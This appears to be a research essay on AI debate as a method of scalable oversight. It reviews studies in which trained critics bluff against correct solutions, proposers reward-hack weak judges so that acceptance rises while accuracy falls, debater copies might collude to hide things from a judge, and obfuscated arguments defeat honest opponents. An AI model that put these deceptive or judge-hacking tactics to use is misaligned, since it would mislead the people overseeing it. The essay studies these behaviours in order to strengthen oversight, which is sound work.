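One critique correctly judged a program to be wrong despite making an error in its own calculation. The program had to calculate how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point of a small tree. In the simplest disputed case, the walk starts at the middle of three points in a row, and the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also got 6 and concluded that the formula was right by accident, after which the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique got 4, and the judge gave the program no chance. The right value is 5, because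 the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique's wrong value didn't count against it because the judge's score depended only on whether the program was correct.

### Whether it matters if the critic misleads

In their post, Kenton and colleagues respond to the worry about dishonest critics by saying that, after training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic "may lie", and debate would still be working as intended if the proposer's first answers were correct and aligned.

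Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much the critic hurts a correct solution compared with a wrong one. The table uses invented percentages to show what can happen.

| Critic | Votes for a correct solution | Votes for a wrong solution | What the proposer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the proposer has hacked the judge | 97% | 96% | Almost nothing about correctness |
| Harsh, but does more damage when there is a real flaw | 40% | 10% | To be correct |
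| Wins nearly every time | 3% | 2% | Almost nothing about correctness |
| Bluffs best against correct solutions | 35% | 50% | To be wrong |

The harsh critic misleads the judge, with most votes going against the correct solution, but it is still effective for training the proposer, which seems to be roughly what Wells and colleagues found. Arcadia Alignment notes that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

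The proposer learns nothing from a critic that wins nearly every time, because each solution gets only eight votes and chance would hide a difference of one percentage point in the critic's win rate. This is consistent with the runs without a word limit, in which the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The defence-lawyer reply therefore doesn't apply to every kind of misleading critic. It works only if something limits how often the critic wins, and the researchers had to add that limit themselves.

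None of these experiments found a critic that did more damage to correct solutions than to wrong ones on average, but such a critic is unlikely in mathematics, where a wrong solution contains a definite error and a correct one can survive checking. In the lease example, the right answer depends on one line in a schedule that few people would read, while the wrong answer rests on a rule that seems to cover the shop. If Alice were a proposer free to choose her answer, and Bob's attacks did more damage to the answer that takes longer to explain, she would learn to tell shopkeepers, wrongly, that they cannot leave. Kenton and colleagues accept that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions.

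The effect of training also depends on the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems with frozen judges and no critic. Before training, Wang measured how often each judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one (the AUC). Across 12 pairings of a model and a judge, the higher the AUC, the less deeply the model tended to end up fooling the judge (correlation −0.69).

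For example, when the smaller model trained with a weak judge, the judge's acceptance rate for its test answers rose from 68% to 100%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a much larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang suggests that the judge's own skill may matter more than the gap between judge and model, but 12 pairings are too few to show which explanation is right, and in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model.

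The proposer must also be able to find the right answer. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines an experiment that seemed to show RLHF teaching a model to deceive people. In the experiment's reading task, the stories had been shortened so much that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. Unable to learn to answer correctly, the model unsurprisingly learned to persuade. With a newer model and some small fixes, the reward hacking disappeared. A proposer given questions it could not answer would be in a similar position, and a critic could do little to help.

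The defence-lawyer reply applies only to debate as a training method. A shopkeeper who reads a debate for advice deals directly with the trained critic, and she could lose the right to leave because of its lies.

Even a critic used only in training is harder to discard than the reply suggests. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the proposer and the critic share one set of weights. The developer can stop asking the model for critiques, but its final answers still come from weights that were trained to attack correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues value debate partly because they fear that rewarding small misdeeds in training could make a model generally willing to let the ends justify the means. Rewarding thousands of bluffs might have the same effect.

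The experiment is somewhat reassuring because the proposer's accuracy held up while the same model was learning to attack correct solutions in its other role. If the model had come to believe those attacks, it would probably have solved fewer problems, so there is no sign that it persuaded itself. Its solutions also lacked the baseline's worst tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. But the researchers judged the model by its final answers to mathematics problems and did not test whether it had become less honest elsewhere.

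A direct test would be to train one proposer that shares its weights with the critic and another that does not, then compare their honesty on tasks unrelated to debate. Keeping separate models would take about twice the memory. If the two proposers were equally honest, developers could worry less about what the critic learns. If the proposer with shared weights were less honest, developers would have to train the critic separately or change what it is rewarded for.

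## Why one-sided advocates can still serve a neutral judge

The shopkeeper doesn't need Alice or Bob to be fair, because together they may show her everything in the lease that settles her question if each presents what helps its own case. Economists have worked out when competing advocates inform a neutral decision maker, and computer scientists have proved related results for AI debate. Only some kinds of entrenchment undermine these results.

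### Showing only what helps

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision maker who gets all her information from people with a stake in the outcome, who can hide facts but cannot invent them. According to *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), how well she does depends a lot on how sophisticated she is. A sophisticated decision maker draws conclusions from silence. If a landlord wants his tenant to stay but shows her no clause that keeps her there, she can infer that the lease has none. An unsophisticated decision maker learns only what somebody shows her, so she does better when the people informing her want different things.

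Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. The lease debate meets this condition because Alice wants the shopkeeper to see clause 14 and the opening line of Schedule C, and Bob wants the shopkeeper to see the rest of the schedule. Neither debater has to believe its side or read the lease impartially.

This is an argument for assigning sides. If both copies of the model wrongly concluded that she had to stay and were free to choose their answers, both might choose "no", and neither would gain by quoting the opening line.

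But assigning sides doesn't help if both sides are wrong. Suppose Alice has to argue that the shopkeeper can leave after two years, and Bob that she can leave after three, when the lease doesn't allow her to leave early at all. Neither debater gains by pointing out the clause that forbids it.

### Why two advocates search harder than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had the facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered what happens when someone has to gather them.

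Suppose an adjudicator must decide whether to raise a shop's rent, cut it or leave it alone. Higher rents next door would be evidence for raising it, and a leaking roof would be evidence for cutting it. Looking for either kind of evidence costs $120 and succeeds 60% of the time. The adjudicator changes the rent if she sees evidence for one side only. If she sees evidence for both sides or neither, she leaves it alone.

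She would like to pay for good evidence, but its quality is hard to write into a contract, so she pays according to her decision. A single investigator gets $600 if the rent changes in either direction. If she hires two advocates instead, each gets $600 only if the rent moves in the direction they argued for.

| Who searches | Chance of being paid | Average pay | Cost of searching | Average profit |
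|---|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator, one side only | 60% | $360 | $120 | $240 |
| One investigator, both sides | 48% | $288 | $240 | $48 |
| Each of two advocates, own side only | 24% | $144 | $120 | $24 |

The investigator who searches both sides gets paid only if exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the investigator earns nothing. Searching one side gives a 60% chance of payment, so the investigator stops there. A larger reward would not help, because a second search would still make payment less likely. Paying when the rent stays unchanged wouldn't help either, since the investigator could then earn money by doing nothing.

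Each advocate gets paid when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. On average, the payment covers the cost of searching, and an advocate who doesn't search gets nothing. So both search, and the adjudicator learns what there is to find on both sides.

The single investigator is a bad choice because pay is tied to the decision. If the adjudicator could pay $200 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would search for evidence on both sides without a loss. The result also depends on how easy evidence is to find. When a search succeeds less than half of the time, evidence on the two sides cancels out less often, and a large enough reward can get one investigator to look for both. Developers who use debate are in the adjudicator's position because they reward the verdict when they cannot grade the arguments.

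Beniers and colleagues found a weakness in this scheme when the advocates search in stages. If the advocate for a rise finds evidence early, the advocate for a cut can at best keep the rent unchanged. That pays nothing, so the advocate for a cut stops looking. To prevent this, the adjudicator has to pay for an unchanged rent too. She can pay less if the advocates take turns, because she can set the later advocate's reward after seeing what the earlier one found.

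Kenton and colleagues' critic was rewarded for every vote it changed, so it had an incentive to look for flaws even when it could not win the verdict. It also had an incentive to invent flaws, which nobody in the economists' model can do because they cannot forge evidence.

An advocate who sincerely disagrees with the judge may search harder still for evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision maker who want the same outcome but start with different beliefs. The further apart their beliefs are, the more reason the adviser has to gather evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals. A debater that had persuaded itself of its side might do the same. The adviser in the model has no opponent, though, and in a debate the opponent can reveal some of what the debater leaves out.

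The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber describe a similar division of labour in their argumentative theory of reasoning. They argue that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. Somebody thinking alone collects reasons for an existing opinion and hardly tests them, but may be quite demanding when somebody else offers the same reasons. If so, one-sided thinking does most harm when nobody disagrees. The language model results from He and colleagues fit this only partly, because debate reduced entrenchment on forecasts but increased it on decisions about papers.

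### What AI debate has to supply

These arguments apply to AI debate only if the debate meets similar conditions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that it will. They point out that debate needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful. This last requirement worries them most because it rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When experimenters assign the sides, one debater defends the correct answer whatever its motives, as long as the correct answer is among the options.

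Equal ability matters because a judge may otherwise see evidence for only one side when evidence exists for both. In the rent example, suppose there is evidence for both a rise and a cut, and one advocate finds their side's evidence 90% of the time while the other finds theirs only 30% of the time. In 63% of such cases (0.9 × 0.7), the adjudicator sees only the stronger advocate's evidence and changes a rent that she should have left alone. Using two copies of the same model removes this difference in ability, though one side may still be easier to argue.

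The judge must also be able to check the evidence. Khan and colleagues' tool could confirm that a quotation was in the story, but not that it meant what the debater claimed. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge often accepted false claims about what the solution said.

The judge can make mistakes as long as those mistakes do not favour falsehood. If the honest debater wins 60% of debates, training still rewards honesty, although it needs more debates. If the honest debater wins only 45%, because the judge is impressed by something liars do more often, training rewards lying.

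Finally, the debaters must not collude. The two advocates in the rent example have a reason to collude. When both find evidence, which happens 36% of the time, the rent stays the same and neither gets paid. If one of them hid its evidence, they could split $600. A debate with only two possible verdicts is safer, because one debater's gain is always the other's loss and there is nothing to split. But having only two verdicts just rules out collusion for reward. Two copies of a model might both want to hide the same thing from the judge, even if one of them lost reward by doing so.

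### False arguments too large to refute

Even when a debate meets all these conditions, an honest debater can lose to an argument that is too large to check. In the prime-counting game from Irving and colleagues' proposal, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. The debaters in their proof have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

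Suppose Alice has to defend the claim that some number is prime, when it is really the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can run a quick test to learn that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these statements is false but can only guess which. If he picks a range without a factor, he is attacking a true statement, and Alice wins.

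Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered the problem in 2020 in debates between people about physics, where it arose without any special mathematics. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because an honest one may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that the honest argument contains a mistake somewhere.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why Alice often can't write out every step in a form that people can check. Even when an AI's own calculation is short, the version that people can follow may be far too long to produce.

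*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that part. In each round, Alice scores if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

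Suppose one of Alice's ten statements is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, and if it is, Bob's estimate is only ten points too low. If she splits a statement into ten again and hides the mistake in the same way, his next error is about one point. Alice can therefore gain very little from a mistake she cannot find herself.

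Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can keep Alice's average reward for false answers low without needing much more computing power than she has. However, Bob can also defeat a true argument by doubting each of its parts a little, so an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. This means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

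For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the proof fails. If Alice can offer only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are true. This makes the protocol less useful but does not help her get a false answer accepted.

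The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get any particular one wrong. The bound on Bob's computing effort grows at least eightfold with each extra part, which restricts Alice to a handful of parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good estimator exists, but a developer would still have to find one through training. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

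*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler replacement, which the same three researchers then worked on with Brown-Cohen. Alice again splits her claim into parts, but now she also says which parts are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he draws one part at random for further debate, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. This repeats until a single small claim remains, which a human checks.

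Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a method. If most of the papers do not, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. If she says only 50 of the 99 support it, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. He can reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error without knowing whether it is true.

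If a debate has three levels of argument and a one in four chance of success at each, it catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. Two hundred such debates catch it about 96% of the time, whereas checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99³, or almost a million, human judgements.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other one does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Such protocols therefore still can't handle long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean and debating only the rest. The lease case is also fragile because it depends on one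 line, but it has few enough steps for the shopkeeper to check them all.

If an argument's conclusion would hold despite a few errors, an opponent may not be needed. Chen and colleagues designed protocols in which a single AI proves its answer and the judge checks a small random sample of the human judgements behind it, so nobody has to defend an assigned side. If the answer would stay the same with 1% of those judgements wrong, the judge needs to check only on the order of 100 of them. However, the whole calculation has to be specified in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument as the debate goes on.

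### Which kinds of entrenchment do harm

These results still hold even if a debater believes its own side and looks only for evidence that supports it. Advocates are expected to do this in the economic models, and Kenton and colleagues expect the same of the critic when they compare it to a defence lawyer. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's opinion of the question does not matter, because he only has to examine the structure of the argument and make a random draw.

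Overconfidence is harmful in some protocols but not in others. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to give probabilities that Alice cannot exploit. The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment would probably be bad at this, since bets kept rising on both sides. An overconfident debater might also stop searching too early. If Bob thinks he has an 83% chance of winning, he will think that rereading the lease can add at most 17 percentage points, but if his real chance is 50%, it could add up to 50.

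A debater who refuses to concede a refuted point does little damage if the judge can check that point. Bob insisted that the landlord must have meant the schedule to cover everybody, but the shopkeeper had already read the line that contradicted this. The damage is greater when the judge relies on the debaters to narrow the dispute. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to accept one half of the range to attack the other. If he disputed both halves at every stage, the judge would have to count the primes herself. The formal protocols prevent this by sending only one part to the next round. Most experiments with language models use free-form speeches, in which a debater can keep disputing everything.

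Failing to see one's own error is more serious. Both guarantees for an honest Alice assume she can answer every part of her argument correctly. If she has convinced herself of something false along the way, she can lose even though her main answer is right.

The problem is worse if Bob shares Alice's mistake. In Li and colleagues' protocol, his random draw might still lead the judge to it. In an ordinary debate, Bob can point out the mistake only if he notices it. Being told to oppose Alice gives him a reason to look, but he may still miss it. If both had overlooked the opening line of Schedule C, Alice would have had no reply to the schedule, and the shopkeeper would probably have ruled for Bob.

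## Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Debate has usually made judges more accurate when the debaters knew something the judge did not. When judges could already see everything relevant, or already knew the answer, some improved after a debate, some did no better and some did worse. Human judges have improved more consistently than language models, but in the most recent study they started from very low accuracy.

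### Questions about a text the judge cannot read

The earliest experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions, with one turn each in the first study and two in a follow-up. According to Kenton and colleagues (2024), neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found a benefit when skilled human debaters could read a story that the judge could not, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

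Khan and colleagues then found a large gain in judges' accuracy when language models debated. The judges chose between the correct answer to a question about a science-fiction story and a tempting wrong one.

| What the judge had | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | not tested | 92.5% |

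The human judges were unusually careful. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They also used best-of-*N* selection to make the debaters more persuasive, which made the judges more accurate because the debater with the correct answer gained more than the opponent did. Making a consultant more persuasive made the judges less accurate.

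Debates of this kind may help mainly by giving the judge quotations from the hidden text, so Kenton and colleagues also tested questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets, and four models of different strengths judged. On reading questions, judges who couldn't see the article did better with a debate than without one, but no better than when they could read the article. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all, compared with answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training is part of the problem, since developers mostly teach models to answer questions rather than judge arguments.

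The lease example falls between these cases. The shopkeeper can look up any line, but she won't read all 300 pages, so in practice much of the lease is hidden from her.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already think (confirmation bias). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate works on judges with strong views. The study recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

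The judges had to decide whether claims were true, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The copies could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. In the consultancy sessions, the judge heard from only one copy.

| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
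|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The leads differed only because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Both the 4.7-point lead and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

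Mainstream judges were easily misled when nobody contradicted the AI. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Mainstream judges abandoned 36% of their initial right answers over all consultancy sessions, but only 13% in debate.

The comparison with consultancy is not entirely fair, because the researchers ran the consultancy sessions first and then invited back for the debates only the 51 of 68 judges who had engaged most thoughtfully. The seven-point gain does not depend on that comparison, but less thoughtful judges might have gained less.

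The experiment is also a weaker test of prior belief than it sounds. Before any debate, sceptics were right about 62% of the claims and mainstream judges about 64%, so a judge's general views did little to predict their answers. Many of the claims, such as one about whether men develop more antibodies than women, have no obvious connection to distrust of vaccines.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. Rahman and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Debate between two advisers reduced the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which judges hear only one adviser, raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges therefore did slightly better after debate than if they had always answered 50%, but worse after consultancy.

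The researchers then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. With no special instructions, it judged 69.8% of claims correctly after a debate, about the same as the people had. When they told it to play one of the human participants, with that person's background and opinions, it judged 77.3% correctly, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew whom it was playing. It is unclear why playing a sceptic or a believer should make a model a better judge.

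Rahman and colleagues tested debate on climate claims, using only language models as judges. These judges became more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one, while debate gave steadier results. But 146 of the 183 claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have scored about 80%.

Judges can also have opinions about the AI itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The model's own answers were correct on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

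People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for people who read neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%. Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. After talking to it, they raised the odds they gave its answer about threefold, compared with about fivefold for people who had not read the arguments. This caution helped them when the model was wrong, but it was wrong only a quarter of the time. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were false.

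### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote one general question and ten specific ones. The general question about aircraft was whether anyone has developed reliable supersonic planes. One specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and gave up. Someone who thinks such planes have never existed will probably choose the second answer.

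Each judge in the debate group answered the general question and one specific question, read a three-round debate about the specific question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered that question again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among these 92 judges and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy group.

The judges' initial accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing because of the study's design. The researchers made sure that about half of the judges held the false general belief, and they wrote each false specific statement to fit that belief. The 45 judges who held it therefore began with only 20% of their answers right. The 47 judges with the true belief began with 61.7% right, and they did no better because the questions were obscure.

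The judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is 53 right answers out of 92. Random guessing would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time, so the experiment shows that debate improved these judges, but not that it made them better than chance. Those who began with the false belief were still right only 44.4% of the time.

In debate, judges who changed their minds moved to the right answer more often than chance would predict. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, so 83% of the switches were in the right direction. Random switching would have produced about 59%, because 59% of the judges had started with the wrong answer. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it.

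The size of the gain is less certain. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Another 232 people, in two groups, read a debate alone before joining group discussions. Both groups started near 50% accuracy, and reading the debate raised it by 11 points in one and 4 in the other. Counting all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points instead of sixteen.

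Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, but this figure, too, is close enough to 50% that chance could explain it. If the result isn't due to chance, it suggests that they learned something about the topic and not just about the question.

A developer could get more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. Judges who gave a confidence of at least 85 after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But the developer would have to discard almost three quarters of the verdicts.

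Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have experts check them. Some are imprecise. For instance, the "true" belief about bioprinting is that it has made fabricating human organs possible, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Language models as judges

The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of eight language models acting as judges. Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so the researchers also tested judges instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows each judge's accuracy before and after the debates.

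| Judge | No assigned belief | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
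| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

Among judges with no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are too large to explain by chance. The three small models at the bottom of the table did badly mainly when the speech for the wrong answer came first.

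Some judges with a false belief became entrenched: they started out mostly wrong and were wrong more often after reading a debate in which one side argued for the truth. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, a loss of only ten right answers out of 198, which could be chance. But when it read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic, its accuracy fell from 14.7% to 5.6%, which is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy clearly fell. Accuracy rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so not all models become entrenched.

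Claude and GPT-5.2 did not become more certain as they became more wrong. Their confidence fell by two or three points, while Qwen2.5's rose.

These judges may have been playing their assigned role rather than resisting the evidence. Their instructions told them to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so it may have been unclear which instruction took priority. The debate may also have shown them which answer suited their role. For example, one true statement in the set is that the pandemic prevented astronomers from taking a *new* image of a black hole in 2020. A judge told that such images are impossible could easily miss that "new" implies an earlier image exists. The debaters had to base every argument on one of the two general beliefs, so the debate made the contradiction obvious. A judge playing its role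 would then move towards its assigned belief whether that belief was true or false, as Claude and GPT-5.2 did.

Consultancy affected Claude differently, moving it towards the consultant's side. Its accuracy therefore fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned the false one. Without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell by about eight percentage points.

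### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic helps a weak judge check a solution that the judge can see. The proposer defended its own solution and the critic could agree or disagree, so neither had an assigned side. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge was always weaker than the debaters.

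They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For correct solutions, let *P* be the share of the judge's acceptances that are right and *R* the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The same formula gives a score for incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepts every solution when 60% are correct is 60% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

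Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems to *When does debate help a weak judge?* in a June update. The table shows macro-F1 for four amounts of information. The second column of scores is for open consultancy.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
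| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

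Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. On code and logic, the improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so having more text was not the reason for debate's advantage there.

On code and logic, debate helped when the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was not enough for debate to help. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge did its own checking in at least 78% of its correct verdicts, with or without a critic. With gpt-oss, this share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, because the judge mostly summarized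 what the critic had said. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so these results cannot show which condition matters more.

Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than their checking suggests. Their scores were within three points of the critic's. When the critic was wrong, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing found 47% of the cases it should have found, compared with 88% when the critic was right. Critics make mistakes on harder problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict.

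Copying the critic's verdicts is harmless only if the critic is honest. Elasky and colleagues' critic had no incentive to lie. But the critic that Google DeepMind trained learned to attack nearly every solution, so a judge that copied its verdicts would have rejected nearly all of them.

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the pairings that benefited on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Google DeepMind found that a rebuttal helped its weakened judge, but in that study the critic was bluffing, so the proposer had something to expose. There may be little for a rebuttal to correct when the critique is honest.

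### What to compare debate with

Researchers disagree about whether consultancy is a fair comparison. When the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%. A judge who scores 70% after a debate would therefore do better than with the first kind of consultancy but worse than with the second.

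Elasky and colleagues consider a consultant that chooses its own position a cleaner baseline than one assigned a position (forced consultancy), because it has no opponent but does not have to argue for something it rejects. Recchia and colleagues add that forced consultancy cannot show what happens when people know an AI's real answer and trust it because it is usually right.

A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, took the opposite view. The commenter argued that oversight has to work on an AI that may be trying to mislead, so the test should include one. Without such an AI, a critic that is free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The commenter added that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts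 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues responded with plain accuracy figures. In the five successful rows, debate beat consultancy by 7.6 to 10.9 points on code and logic, but by only 2.5 and 5.0 points on mathematics.

Consultancy can also be a weak baseline when the consultant's speeches make the judge perform worse. On mathematics, gpt-oss as the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer defended it, and 0.746 after a full debate. Debate beat consultancy here, but it only returned the judge to about the score it had without any arguments.

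Debate looks weakest when compared with simply asking a good model. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly without debate, so people would have been right far more often if they had copied its answers instead of reading the debates and deciding for themselves. But copying works only if the model is honest, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where it might not be. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a consultant that chose its own answer convinced the judge equally often whether that answer was right or wrong.

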